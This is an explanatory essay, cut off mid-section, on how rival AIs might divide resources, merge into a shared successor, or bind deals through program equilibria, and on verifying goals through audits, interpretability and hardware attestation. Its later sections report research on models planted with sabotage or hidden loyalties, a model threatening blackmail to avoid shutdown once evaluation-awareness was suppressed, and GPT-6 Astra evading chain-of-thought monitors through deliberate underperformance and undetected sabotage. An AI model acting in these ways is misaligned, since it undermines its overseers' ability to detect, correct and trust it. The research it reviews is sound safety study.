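Rivals who don't want to mix their goals can divide the resources and have a neutral enforcer guard the border. A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* compared this to a market economy, where enforced property rights let people make deals without trusting each other. The enforcer only has to know who owns what and be able to stop trespassers. Nobody has to extract the rivals' goals from their networks, and a mistake about what a rival wants does no harm because that rival still runs its own territory.

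When there are many powers, the others might act together to enforce a treaty between two of them. The last two powers would have to build an enforcer. It would need to be strong enough to defeat either of them, so if it secretly worked for A, it could take everything from B, just as a false successor could. It would also have to keep its forces for as long as the border lasted. An enforcer may be easier to specify than a successor with mixed goals, but its makers would have to trust it just as much.

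The choice between a guarded border and a merger could matter a great deal to everyone else. Hanson has argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines, much like retirees living on their savings in a foreign country, if the machines kept the peace with humans through the same laws they used among themselves. Dai objected that AIs that merge don't need laws to keep the peace with each other. Humans would then lose the protection of sharing a legal system that the AIs depended on.

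Gatlen suggests a lottery over which AI survives. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an American and a Chinese AI build a joint successor. He supposes that if they fought, the American AI would have a 40 per cent chance of winning and the Chinese AI 10 per cent, with a 50 per cent chance that both would be destroyed. They could instead agree to a lottery that gives the American AI an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the Chinese AI 20 per cent. This doubles each side's chance and removes the risk of mutual destruction.

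The rivals would have to bargain over the odds even in a lottery. The 80-20 odds keep the 4 to 1 ratio between the two sides' chances in a war, but the rivals have no particular reason to accept this ratio. The American AI would prefer any chance above 40 per cent to war, and the Chinese AI any chance above 10 per cent. If each cares only about its chance of surviving, the Nash bargaining solution equally divides the 50 percentage points they save by avoiding war, giving the American AI a 65 per cent chance and the Chinese AI 35 per cent.

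A lottery avoids the problem of combining goals, but the two sides would still have to trust each other. Gatlen asks how each side could be sure that the loser was really deleted, without giving either side the power to delete the other before the draw. A stronger third party could enforce the result, but there isn't one. He thinks problems like this may make any form of cooperation too difficult.

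### When is a merger worth the risk?

If both sides can use every resource equally well, they gain little by merging. A and B could divide their 100 units 58 to 42, hold a lottery that gives A a 58 per cent chance of winning everything, or build a successor that follows the same split. If they are neutral about risk, all three options are worth the same to them, ignoring the resources spent on enforcement. If they dislike risk, they will prefer the division or the successor to the lottery. If each needs 60 per cent of the universe, no division can satisfy both, and a merger is no better than a lottery.

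When the same resources can serve both goals, a merger does better than dividing them. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants to turn as much matter as possible into steel. If they divide 100 units of matter 58 to 42 and ignore each other's goals, the first might make 58 units of plastic paperclips and the second 42 units of steel girders. A merged successor could make 100 units of steel paperclips, which would satisfy both goals completely. A treaty could get the same result by requiring all paperclips to be steel and all steel to be made into paperclips, but then each AI would have to inspect the other's factories.

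The hundred star systems are a less extreme case. Dividing them gives the AIs 90 loads of paperclips and 60 of thumbtacks. A lottery for all the systems, which the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, gives the same amounts in expectation, since the winner would make 150 loads of its own product. Merging after a suitable random draw for the weights gives them an expected 110 and 80. But if the successor turns out to want something else, both get nothing. The table shows how large a risk of this each AI would accept before it preferred the alternative.

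| Alternative to merging | Loads of paperclips and thumbtacks | Risk the paperclip AI would accept | Risk the thumbtack AI would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 72 and 48 | 35% | 40% |
| Division or lottery | 90 and 60 | 18% | 25% |
| Treaty, policing costs each side 15 loads | 95 and 65 | 14% | 19% |
| Treaty, policing costs each side 5 loads | 105 and 75 | 5% | 6% |

Two AIs whose only alternative is war should therefore merge even if they have serious doubts about the successor. If they can police a treaty with few resources, they should merge only if they are almost certain that the successor will do what they agreed. A treaty can also break down, which makes merging somewhat more attractive. If the treaty that takes fewer resources to police had a 10 per cent chance of ending immediately in war, the paperclip AI would accept a risk of up to about 8 per cent that the successor would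 not do what they agreed, and the thumbtack AI would accept up to about 10 per cent.

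## How could reading each other's code make an agreement hold?

The treaty between the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI works only if both carry out the swap. Game theorists have studied a way to achieve this, in which each side lets a computer program act for it and each program can read the other's code before acting. If this works, rivals can keep an agreement without merging or policing each other.

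### Why the swap fails

After the division, the paperclip AI has 30 systems of each kind and the thumbtack AI has 20 of each kind. Under the treaty, each AI gives the other 20 systems suited to the other's product. Each of these systems is worth one load to the AI that gives it up and two to the AI that receives it. Suppose the AIs must act at the same time, will never deal with each other again, and have nobody to enforce the treaty. The table shows how many loads of paperclips and thumbtacks they end up with.

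| | Thumbtack AI hands over | Thumbtack AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI hands over | 110 and 80 | 70 and 100 |
| Paperclip AI keeps | 130 and 40 | 90 and 60 |

If the thumbtack AI hands over its systems, the paperclip AI gets 130 loads by keeping its own and 110 by handing them over. If the thumbtack AI keeps its systems, the paperclip AI gets 90 by keeping its own and 70 by handing them over. Keeping is better by 20 loads either way, and the same is true for the thumbtack AI. So both keep their systems and get 90 and 60, although they would get 110 and 80 if both handed them over. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means handing over the systems and defecting means keeping them.

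### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players choose programs instead of actions. Each program receives the other's text as input, and its output determines what its player does. This is possible because a program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with its own text. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

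If both AIs submit this program, both hand over their systems. If the paperclip AI submits anything else, the thumbtack AI keeps its systems, and the paperclip AI gets at most 90 loads instead of 110. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Unlike in the original dilemma, a side that switches to a cheating program also changes what the other side does.

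The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

This approach works only if the two programs match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a stray comment in one program is enough to make both defect, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to judge every program on the list in advance.

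### Cooperating by proof

Running the other program to see what it does would be more flexible. But if both programs try this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

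Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection seems as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation.

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program could then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
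2. Step 1 relies only on the text of the programs, so it can itself be written out as a proof. We can therefore prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever we can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", we can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
4. Both programs find this proof, and both cooperate.

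A self-referring sentence shows why the third step works. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard way of constructing such sentences. Suppose L is provable. Then we have a proof that if L is provable, both programs cooperate. We can also prove that L is provable, by writing out its proof and checking it. Together, these two proofs give us a proof that both programs cooperate, so by step 1 they do.

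So if L is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what L states, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, both programs cooperate.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these defect against each other, even though two of the suspicious programs cooperate. The argument is the same, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

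Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the trusting program cooperates and loses its systems.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so it needs a limit on their length. The 2016 paper on Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but Duclaux and colleagues consider even the limited search impractical. They worked out how their programs behave by proving theorems about them, without running the searches. Some pairings remain unsettled because one program cooperates only when its own search fails. To predict that cooperation, the other program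 needs a proof that the search will fail, and this proof may be longer than the predicting program's limit allows.

FairBot has another flaw from a selfish point of view. If the thumbtack AI hands over its systems whatever happens, a paperclip AI that uses FairBot cooperates and gets 110 loads, when defecting would have gotten it 130. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

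"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" defends PrudentBot's exploitation of unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but the host doesn't owe it anything for not doing so. The comparison is harder to accept if the unconditional cooperator is a person or a weaker AI that can't make its help depend on how others treat it, since PrudentBot would exploit them too.

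### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for one program to simulate another without looping forever. The first program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate every time.

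A player that always defects gains very little. If the paperclip AI keeps its systems, the thumbtack AI's program still hands over its own systems 5 per cent of the time. The paperclip AI then gets an average of 0.05 × 130 + 0.95 × 90 = 92 loads, compared with the 110 it would get by cooperating. In this example, defecting leaves it worse off as long as the program's chance of cooperating without a simulation is below one half.

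Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. The simulating program does much the same within a single game, but it copies the other player's move from a simulated game instead of a previous round. Oesterheld also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game.

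The method works less well with three players. Each program must simulate two others, so with a 5 per cent chance of stopping, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the number grows exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) develops simulating programs that can sustain a much wider range of outcomes. But unless the programs all share the same random numbers, they can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

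Rivals don't have to agree on which method to use. Oesterheld proved in a 2022 note that a simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will, and Löb's theorem then applies as before. PrudentBot also cooperates with a simulating program if PrudentBot tolerates that program occasionally cooperating with a defector. But programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves end up in mutual defection with the others.

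### Lopsided deals hold too

These results show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will be fair. Tennenholtz also proved that any outcome the players could reach can be a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

In the swap, for example, the two AIs could submit identical programs under which the thumbtack AI hands over all 20 of its systems and the paperclip AI hands over only 11. If the programs differ, neither hands over anything. The paperclip AI then gets 90 − 11 + 40 = 119 loads and the thumbtack AI gets 60 − 20 + 22 = 62. The thumbtack AI gains only two loads, but it would get at most 60 with any other program. The reverse arrangement, in which the thumbtack AI takes nearly all the gains, is just as stable.

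Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching programs alone. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* studies a version in which payoffs shrink the longer the programs run, and it also finds a wide range of possible outcomes.

The players also can't settle the matter by looking for the best program. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program, someone can write another that cooperates with everyone else and defects against that one. They also acknowledge a bargaining problem that they don't solve, which arises when programs like FairBot play more complicated games. The two AIs must still choose between a split of 110 and 80, one of 119 and 62, and the others on offer. If each AI submits a program that insists on the split it prefers, both can end up with nothing from the swap, unless their programs can renegotiate.

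Competition between programs might favour good equilibria over bad ones. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs, including FairBot with a limit on proof length, and found 21 basic equilibria in three groups. In the first group, everyone cooperates and each player scores 2. The second group is a single equilibrium in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18 and each scores 1.5 on average. In the third group, everyone defects and each player scores 0.

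The researchers then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common when it scores above the average. Every population ended in full cooperation, and when they used a set of ten programs instead, 97.5 per cent did. This is encouraging, but the results depend on which programs the researchers included, and two powers that meet only once don't have a population of earlier players to learn from. The game was also symmetrical, and its only actions were to cooperate or defect, so the results give little evidence about whether competition would remove a lopsided split.

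If such programs can bind both sides, they weaken the case for merging. Each AI could make its handover conditional on the other's, so the two could get the full 110 and 80 without policing, and neither would have to trust a successor with everything it owns. Mutual transparency, the fifth step in the argument for merging, therefore supports treaties at least as much as mergers.

### Language models that read each other's programs

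People designed FairBot and its relatives so that theorems about them could be proved. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write strategies of this general kind.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names disguised, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. Strategies that used chance were harder to predict.

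This might be accurate enough for the swap. The paperclip AI risks losing 20 loads by handing over its systems and could gain 20. So if the alternative is that both sides keep everything, it only needs to think the other side is more likely than not to cooperate. But nobody wrote the strategies in the test to fool a reader, as a rival might.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

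Agents of every type generally scored highest when paired with a cooperative agent. The deceptive and purely selfish agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the scores to simulate evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. When they did the same for a game about collecting coins on a grid, the purely selfish agents took over.

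These experiments show that language models can take part in such games, but they are weak evidence that reading code makes models cooperate. The agents' programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten stages and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which relies only on the opponent's past moves. Since each program played ten rounds, it could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. Two powers deciding whether to hand over their weapons may have no earlier rounds to rely on.

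### The dispute between Hotz and Yudkowsky

In a 2023 debate, the programmer George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, disagreed about whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky argued that they would have strong reasons to find a way to cooperate and would be clever enough to do so. The next day, Hotz wrote on his blog, geohot, that he was "99% sure this is impossible" for two complex systems in the real world with limited time.

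Hotz accepted that the proofs work for the special class of programs that Barasz and colleagues studied, but thought they clearly don't work for programs in general. He expected AIs to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can interpret, and couldn't see how practical AIs would prove anything like this about each other. He also thought a negotiator would be foolish to show the other side its source code.

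Hotz is right that no method can prove how every possible program will behave, but the players only have to predict the two programs they submit. FairBot defects whenever it can't find a proof, so a player that wants its cooperation has a good reason to submit a simple program.

A commenter on the debate used this point to answer both of Hotz's objections. Each AI can build a separate negotiator, a program that is easy to analyse and represents its interests, so the AIs don't have to read each other. The two negotiators meet in a sealed arena, where they can read each other and reach an agreement. The arena reveals only the outcome, so neither AI sees the other's code or negotiator. Even humans could use such an arena, although nobody can read their source code.

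Another commenter replied that each AI would send a negotiator that knew nothing of its real goals, let it win as many concessions as possible, and then ignore the verdict, with no neutral party to stop it. The first commenter had already said that getting the AIs to respect the verdict was the main difficulty, but considered it a separate problem. On this view, if the AIs lie to each other about whether they will honour a verdict, that is just another wasteful conflict, which they would have reason to negotiate away.

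The second commenter's objection seems stronger. In Tennenholtz's game, a program's output is the player's action, and the player can't change it afterwards. If the arena only announces that both AIs should hand over 20 systems, they face the original dilemma again, and the paperclip AI can still get 130 loads by keeping its own. Both AIs would gain from solving this problem, but they would also gain from cooperating in the original dilemma, and that isn't enough to make them cooperate.

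The AIs could put the 40 systems under the arena's control before the negotiators meet, so that the arena can carry out its own verdict. They would then have to build an arena that both trust with those systems, which is a smaller version of the problem of building a trustworthy successor. But if the arena turned out to be a trick, each AI would lose only the 20 systems it had put in.

Revealing only part of the code might also answer Hotz's worry about secrecy. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program limited information about its opponent and found that cooperation generally increased with the amount of information. But they also proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. For the two AIs, this means that both keep their systems. A partial view can therefore help only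 if it reveals the behaviour that matters and the code shown is the code that runs.

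## Could real AI systems prove to each other what they want?

FairBot is a short program that people wrote, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which contain billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Nobody can work out from those numbers how the system will behave in every situation. Rivals that are neural networks, or that own them, need some other way to check what they are agreeing to.

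There are three things they might want to check:

- The other side's present goals. B may want to know what A really values, and how much A dislikes risk, before it agrees to a split.
- Which system is running. A might show B a harmless program while a different one controls its forces.
- The goals of a successor AI that the two sides build together.

A's present goals matter less in a merger than under a treaty, because under a treaty A keeps its forces and B has to monitor A for as long as the treaty lasts.

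### Checking a successor

Dai expected a successor to be the easiest of these to check, because it has had no chance to prepare for an inspection. Both sides can choose its training data and watch the computers that train it. If they fix every random choice in advance, each side could in principle repeat the training on its own machines and confirm that it produces the same model.

But this would only prove that nobody had tampered with the training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Two honest rivals could watch every step and still end up with a successor whose goals neither chose. They would need a reliable way to give an AI a chosen goal, which is a large part of what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem.

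Gatlen doubts that even a very capable AI would solve this problem quickly. In *AI 2027*, an AI takes about a month to build a successor that serves its goals. Gatlen gives it a 7.4 per cent chance of succeeding in that time and a 21.3 per cent chance of believing it has succeeded. These are guesses, but they imply that an AI satisfied with its successor would be mistaken roughly two-thirds of the time or more.

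Some evidence comes from much simpler cases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have one of 14 odd behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Their main models all showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, and only seven passed. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. A 60-40 weighting of two rivals' utilities is a far more exact goal than a tendency to flatter.

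### Where a neural network keeps its goals

Dai's plan for merging two neural networks depends on isolating the parts that represent their goals. Others doubt that AIs could read each other well enough. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, an online post, compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. It suggests that this would need much better interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

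Interpretability researchers have begun to find goals of a limited kind in language models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a model programming tasks with two to four steps. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose combined output indicated which step the model would do next. The researchers fed this output into a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the step. Using output from the end of the preceding line of code, the description matched the model's next step about 60 per cent of the time. Using output from a moment later, but still before the model began the step, it matched more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted the same output into a program in another language, the model carried out the step there in up to 96 per cent of cases. The AI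 that graded these matches also gave credit for partial ones.

But the goals were short-term steps that the researchers had listed in the model's instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model keeps rereading the instructions, comparing them with what it has written so far, and doing whatever remains, rather than carrying a goal forward as it works. If so, the goal depends on the instructions as well as the network, and an inspector who sees only the network can't tell what the model will do when its owner changes the instructions.

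The goal was also hard to remove. When the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still do most of its work. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. This doesn't rule out Dai's proposal for a differently designed AI, but it suggests that rivals can't expect to find a goal in one small part of a model, where they could extract it and average it with another AI's goal.

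### Reading unspoken concepts

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading some of what a model is processing but not writing down. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the network's internal activity affects the chance that the model will output that word, now or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. Applying these averages to the activity at a given moment produces a ranked list of words.

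The lens often shows words that the model never writes. For example, if someone asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" before the model answers "8". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6", so it was using the pattern to work out its answer.

The lens can also reveal a planted goal. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a model that other researchers had trained in a way that led it to sabotage code. As the model began to respond to ordinary programming requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even though its answers looked unremarkable. No such words appeared for an unmodified model. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the paper's other findings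 on a model with publicly available weights.

Behavioural tests could mislead a rival, since an AI might behave well partly because it has recognised the inspection. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never tried blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model threatened blackmail some of the time.

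The researchers do not claim that the J-lens is enough to monitor a model. It reads less than a tenth of the model's activity, and well-practised behaviour can bypass that part. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish text, the model said the text was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit could become just as automatic, and the J-lens could then miss it.

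The lens also produces a list of words without showing how they are related. Suppose two rivals inspect their successor and see "paperclips", "thumbtacks" and "balance". Those words would fit a 60-40 weighting as well as a 40-60 one, and that difference can determine how much each rival gets.

### When written reasoning becomes less reliable

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring worked less well for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score on OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. In tests that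 pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

Yet Astra also seems to behave better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also found no evidence that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A company choosing between its own models may accept worse monitoring in return for better behaviour. But a rival deciding whether to give up its weapons needs evidence it can check for itself, and the chain of thought now provides less of that evidence.

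Part of Astra's reasoning never appears as text. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a more efficient design, called recurrent depth, that leaves some steps inside the network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that whether hidden reasoning is harder to monitor depends on the task and the monitor. Extra training on text versions of the hidden reasoning closed a gap in the monitors' performance on maths problems, but not on question answering.

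### How often does an audit find a hidden goal?

The most useful numbers come from AuditBench, which has 56 models that don't admit to their planted behaviours when asked. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the auditor could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another AI to write many different openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity did worse, and one lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent.

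The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It gave little help with models that had learned from example conversations and then undergone the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. A rival with something to hide would presumably choose whatever training was hardest to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

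Newer methods look better on narrower tests. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* worked on all seven models that passed its screening. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) presents a method for identifying which of several possible hidden instructions led a model to write a set of ordinary-looking answers. In the clearest case, it could tell a model with secret orders to harm the user from one without them, even when it used a model from a different family. An inspector could therefore use it without seeing inside the rival's network, but only if the real instruction was among the possibilities being tested.

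Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A has rigged their successor. An audit would catch a rigged successor 58 per cent of the time and would never accuse an honest one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the successor is rigged falls to 22 per cent. This is just below the 24 per cent limit for accepting an offer of 42 units, so B would now agree to merge. If B could only chat with the successor and found nothing wrong, the risk would fall to 30 per cent, and B would still refuse.

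Rivals who could easily police a treaty would need a much better audit. In the earlier comparison, the paperclip AI preferred such a treaty to a merger unless the risk was below about 5 per cent. If the risk started at 40 per cent, an audit would have to catch 92 per cent of rigged successors to lower it to that 5 per cent. Even the 58 per cent figure is generous, because AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the ten guesses is right. The auditor would also make ten guesses about an honest successor, and B would have to decide which to believe.

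### The weaker side's problem

An audit is even harder when the other side is more capable. Gatlen compares the weaker AI's position to the lemon problem in economics, named after American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so the cars left on the market are worse, and buyers offer even less.

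Suppose half of the AIs in A's position would rig the successor. B would then need an offer of at least 64 of the 100 units to make up for the risk, which is more than an honest A would ever offer. A dishonest A could offer 64 because it doesn't intend to deliver them, so B should treat an offer that large as a sign of bad faith. No deal is possible, even though B and an honest A would both gain from one.

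A could offer B a better tool for inspecting the successor, but then B would have to inspect the tool. Programmers call a version of this the "trusting trust" problem. A program whose source code looks harmless may do something else if the software or the machine that runs it is compromised. In a merger, this problem applies to everything B uses to check A's work.

The rivals could instead let B build the successor while A inspects it. A, the more capable of the two, would then do the inspecting, and B would only have to understand its own work. But the successor would be no more advanced than B could make it, and A might still find a way to interfere. B would also need to know how to give the successor the agreed goals.

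### Auditors that keep secrets

Rivals may be able to verify some things without reading each other's minds. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes that two organisations, A and B, jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor then examines all of A's data, asks for anything important that seems missing, and writes a report for both sides. The report also describes how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

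This could solve the problem of the strong army with a weak point, because the auditor could confirm the army's strength without telling the rival where to attack. It could also check whether A had handed over its 20 star systems or was secretly building weapons.

The auditor's verdict depends on the data it is given, and A might give it fake records, so Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect counterfeit environments. If both sides use auditors based on the same AI model, a flaw or bias in that model will affect both. The auditor's report could also leak information. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* found that a model's preferences leave traces even in sequences of numbers it generates, so rivals with dangerous secrets might limit the auditor to yes-or-no answers.

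Forethought thinks the most useful versions are technically difficult. With low confidence, it suggests legal, financial and supply-chain audits as early uses. In those cases the parties can usually go to court if the auditor fails, which two rival superpowers can't do. If they are the last two powers, they would also have to build the auditor themselves.

### Hardware that reports what it is running

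Hardware attestation is a way to check which program is running. A chip contains a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the program's contents and signs the hash with the key. The other side checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program it expected. Changing even one of the successor's numbers would produce a different hash.

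This proves that a particular chip loaded a particular program, as long as the key is still secret and the chip's maker is honest. It doesn't prove what the program wants, so it is most useful for a program that both sides already understand, such as a small negotiator or the program that holds the 40 star systems and carries out the swap. For a neural network, it confirms that the network running today is the one the inspectors saw yesterday, but they still don't understand it.

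It also provides no information about other machines. A commenter on the Hotz-Yudkowsky debate imagined solving this by putting a secure component from a trusted third party in every computer ever made. The component could send a signed report of everything in the machine's memory and storage. But its supplier could spy on everyone, and a rival with its own chip factory could leave the component out.

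Commercial chips already offer simple forms of attestation, which cloud companies use to reassure customers about their data. But in 2018, researchers extracted the signing keys from Intel processors in an attack called Foreshadow. A rival state or AI would have far more resources than those researchers and would physically possess its own chips. Forethought's list of research topics still includes whether someone could show exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties.

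### Inspecting computing sites

Training a large AI takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a large computing site is hard to hide. Inspectors can count the chips, measure the power they draw, and check that equipment the parties agreed to switch off stays off. These checks show how much computing power a rival has at the inspected sites, but not what the computers are doing, unless the chips can also provide evidence of which programs they are running.

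Once someone has trained an AI, it is much easier to hide. The model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied contains about 32 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 64 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. A commenter on Dai's post about AI coordination wrote that humans have trouble hiding from punishment because they have bodies, but an AI that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break an agreement easily. A hidden copy still needs chips to run on, so inspectors could limit what it can do without finding it.

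Counting chips and measuring power are the most mature of these methods, because human inspectors could do both with ordinary equipment. The inspectors would need access to every large site, and a rival might fear that they would learn its secrets. Forethought suggests, as a distant possibility, that robots could inspect offices and interview employees.

### Is slightly better technology enough?

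In the exchange about a hundred AGIs, the advocate of mergers thought slightly better information technology would be enough. This is plausible for promises about things inspectors can count, such as chips or star systems. Better auditors and chips that are harder to tamper with could make many such promises checkable. Most of the remaining work is engineering.

Proof is much less plausible for goals. The J-lens and the work on goal encoding are real progress, and they appeared within months of each other. But they reveal only a few of the concepts a model is using or the next step in a short task, while a merger depends on how an AI will weigh two sides' interests in untested situations. Astra also shows that a more capable model can be harder to monitor. Future AIs will be better inspectors, but an AI capable of proving its good intentions may also be able to fake that proof.

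A dependable method of giving an AI a chosen goal would change this. Rivals who both understood the method wouldn't have to inspect the successor's goals directly. They could watch each other follow the method, then use attestation to confirm that the resulting system was the one they had put in charge. But developing such a method would require solving much of the alignment problem, which is far more than a slight improvement in technology. Until that happens, rivals will find a treaty about chips and weapons easier to verify than a merger, because a merger stakes everything on the successor's goals, which are what they are worst at checking.

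## What stops a party from reneging once power shifts?

A deal can fail even if each side can read the other's goals perfectly. In the LessWrong exchange about a hundred AGIs, the objector asked how anyone could know whether a party would renege after an earlier version of it had agreed to split the future fairly. The Nash solution and its alternatives treat a deal as a single event, but the rivals have to keep the deal over time, and one of them may become much stronger than it was when it agreed.

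Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon considers it one of the two main reasons rational states fight, the other being hidden information. It can arise even when both sides are honest, understand each other's motives and want to avoid a war.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

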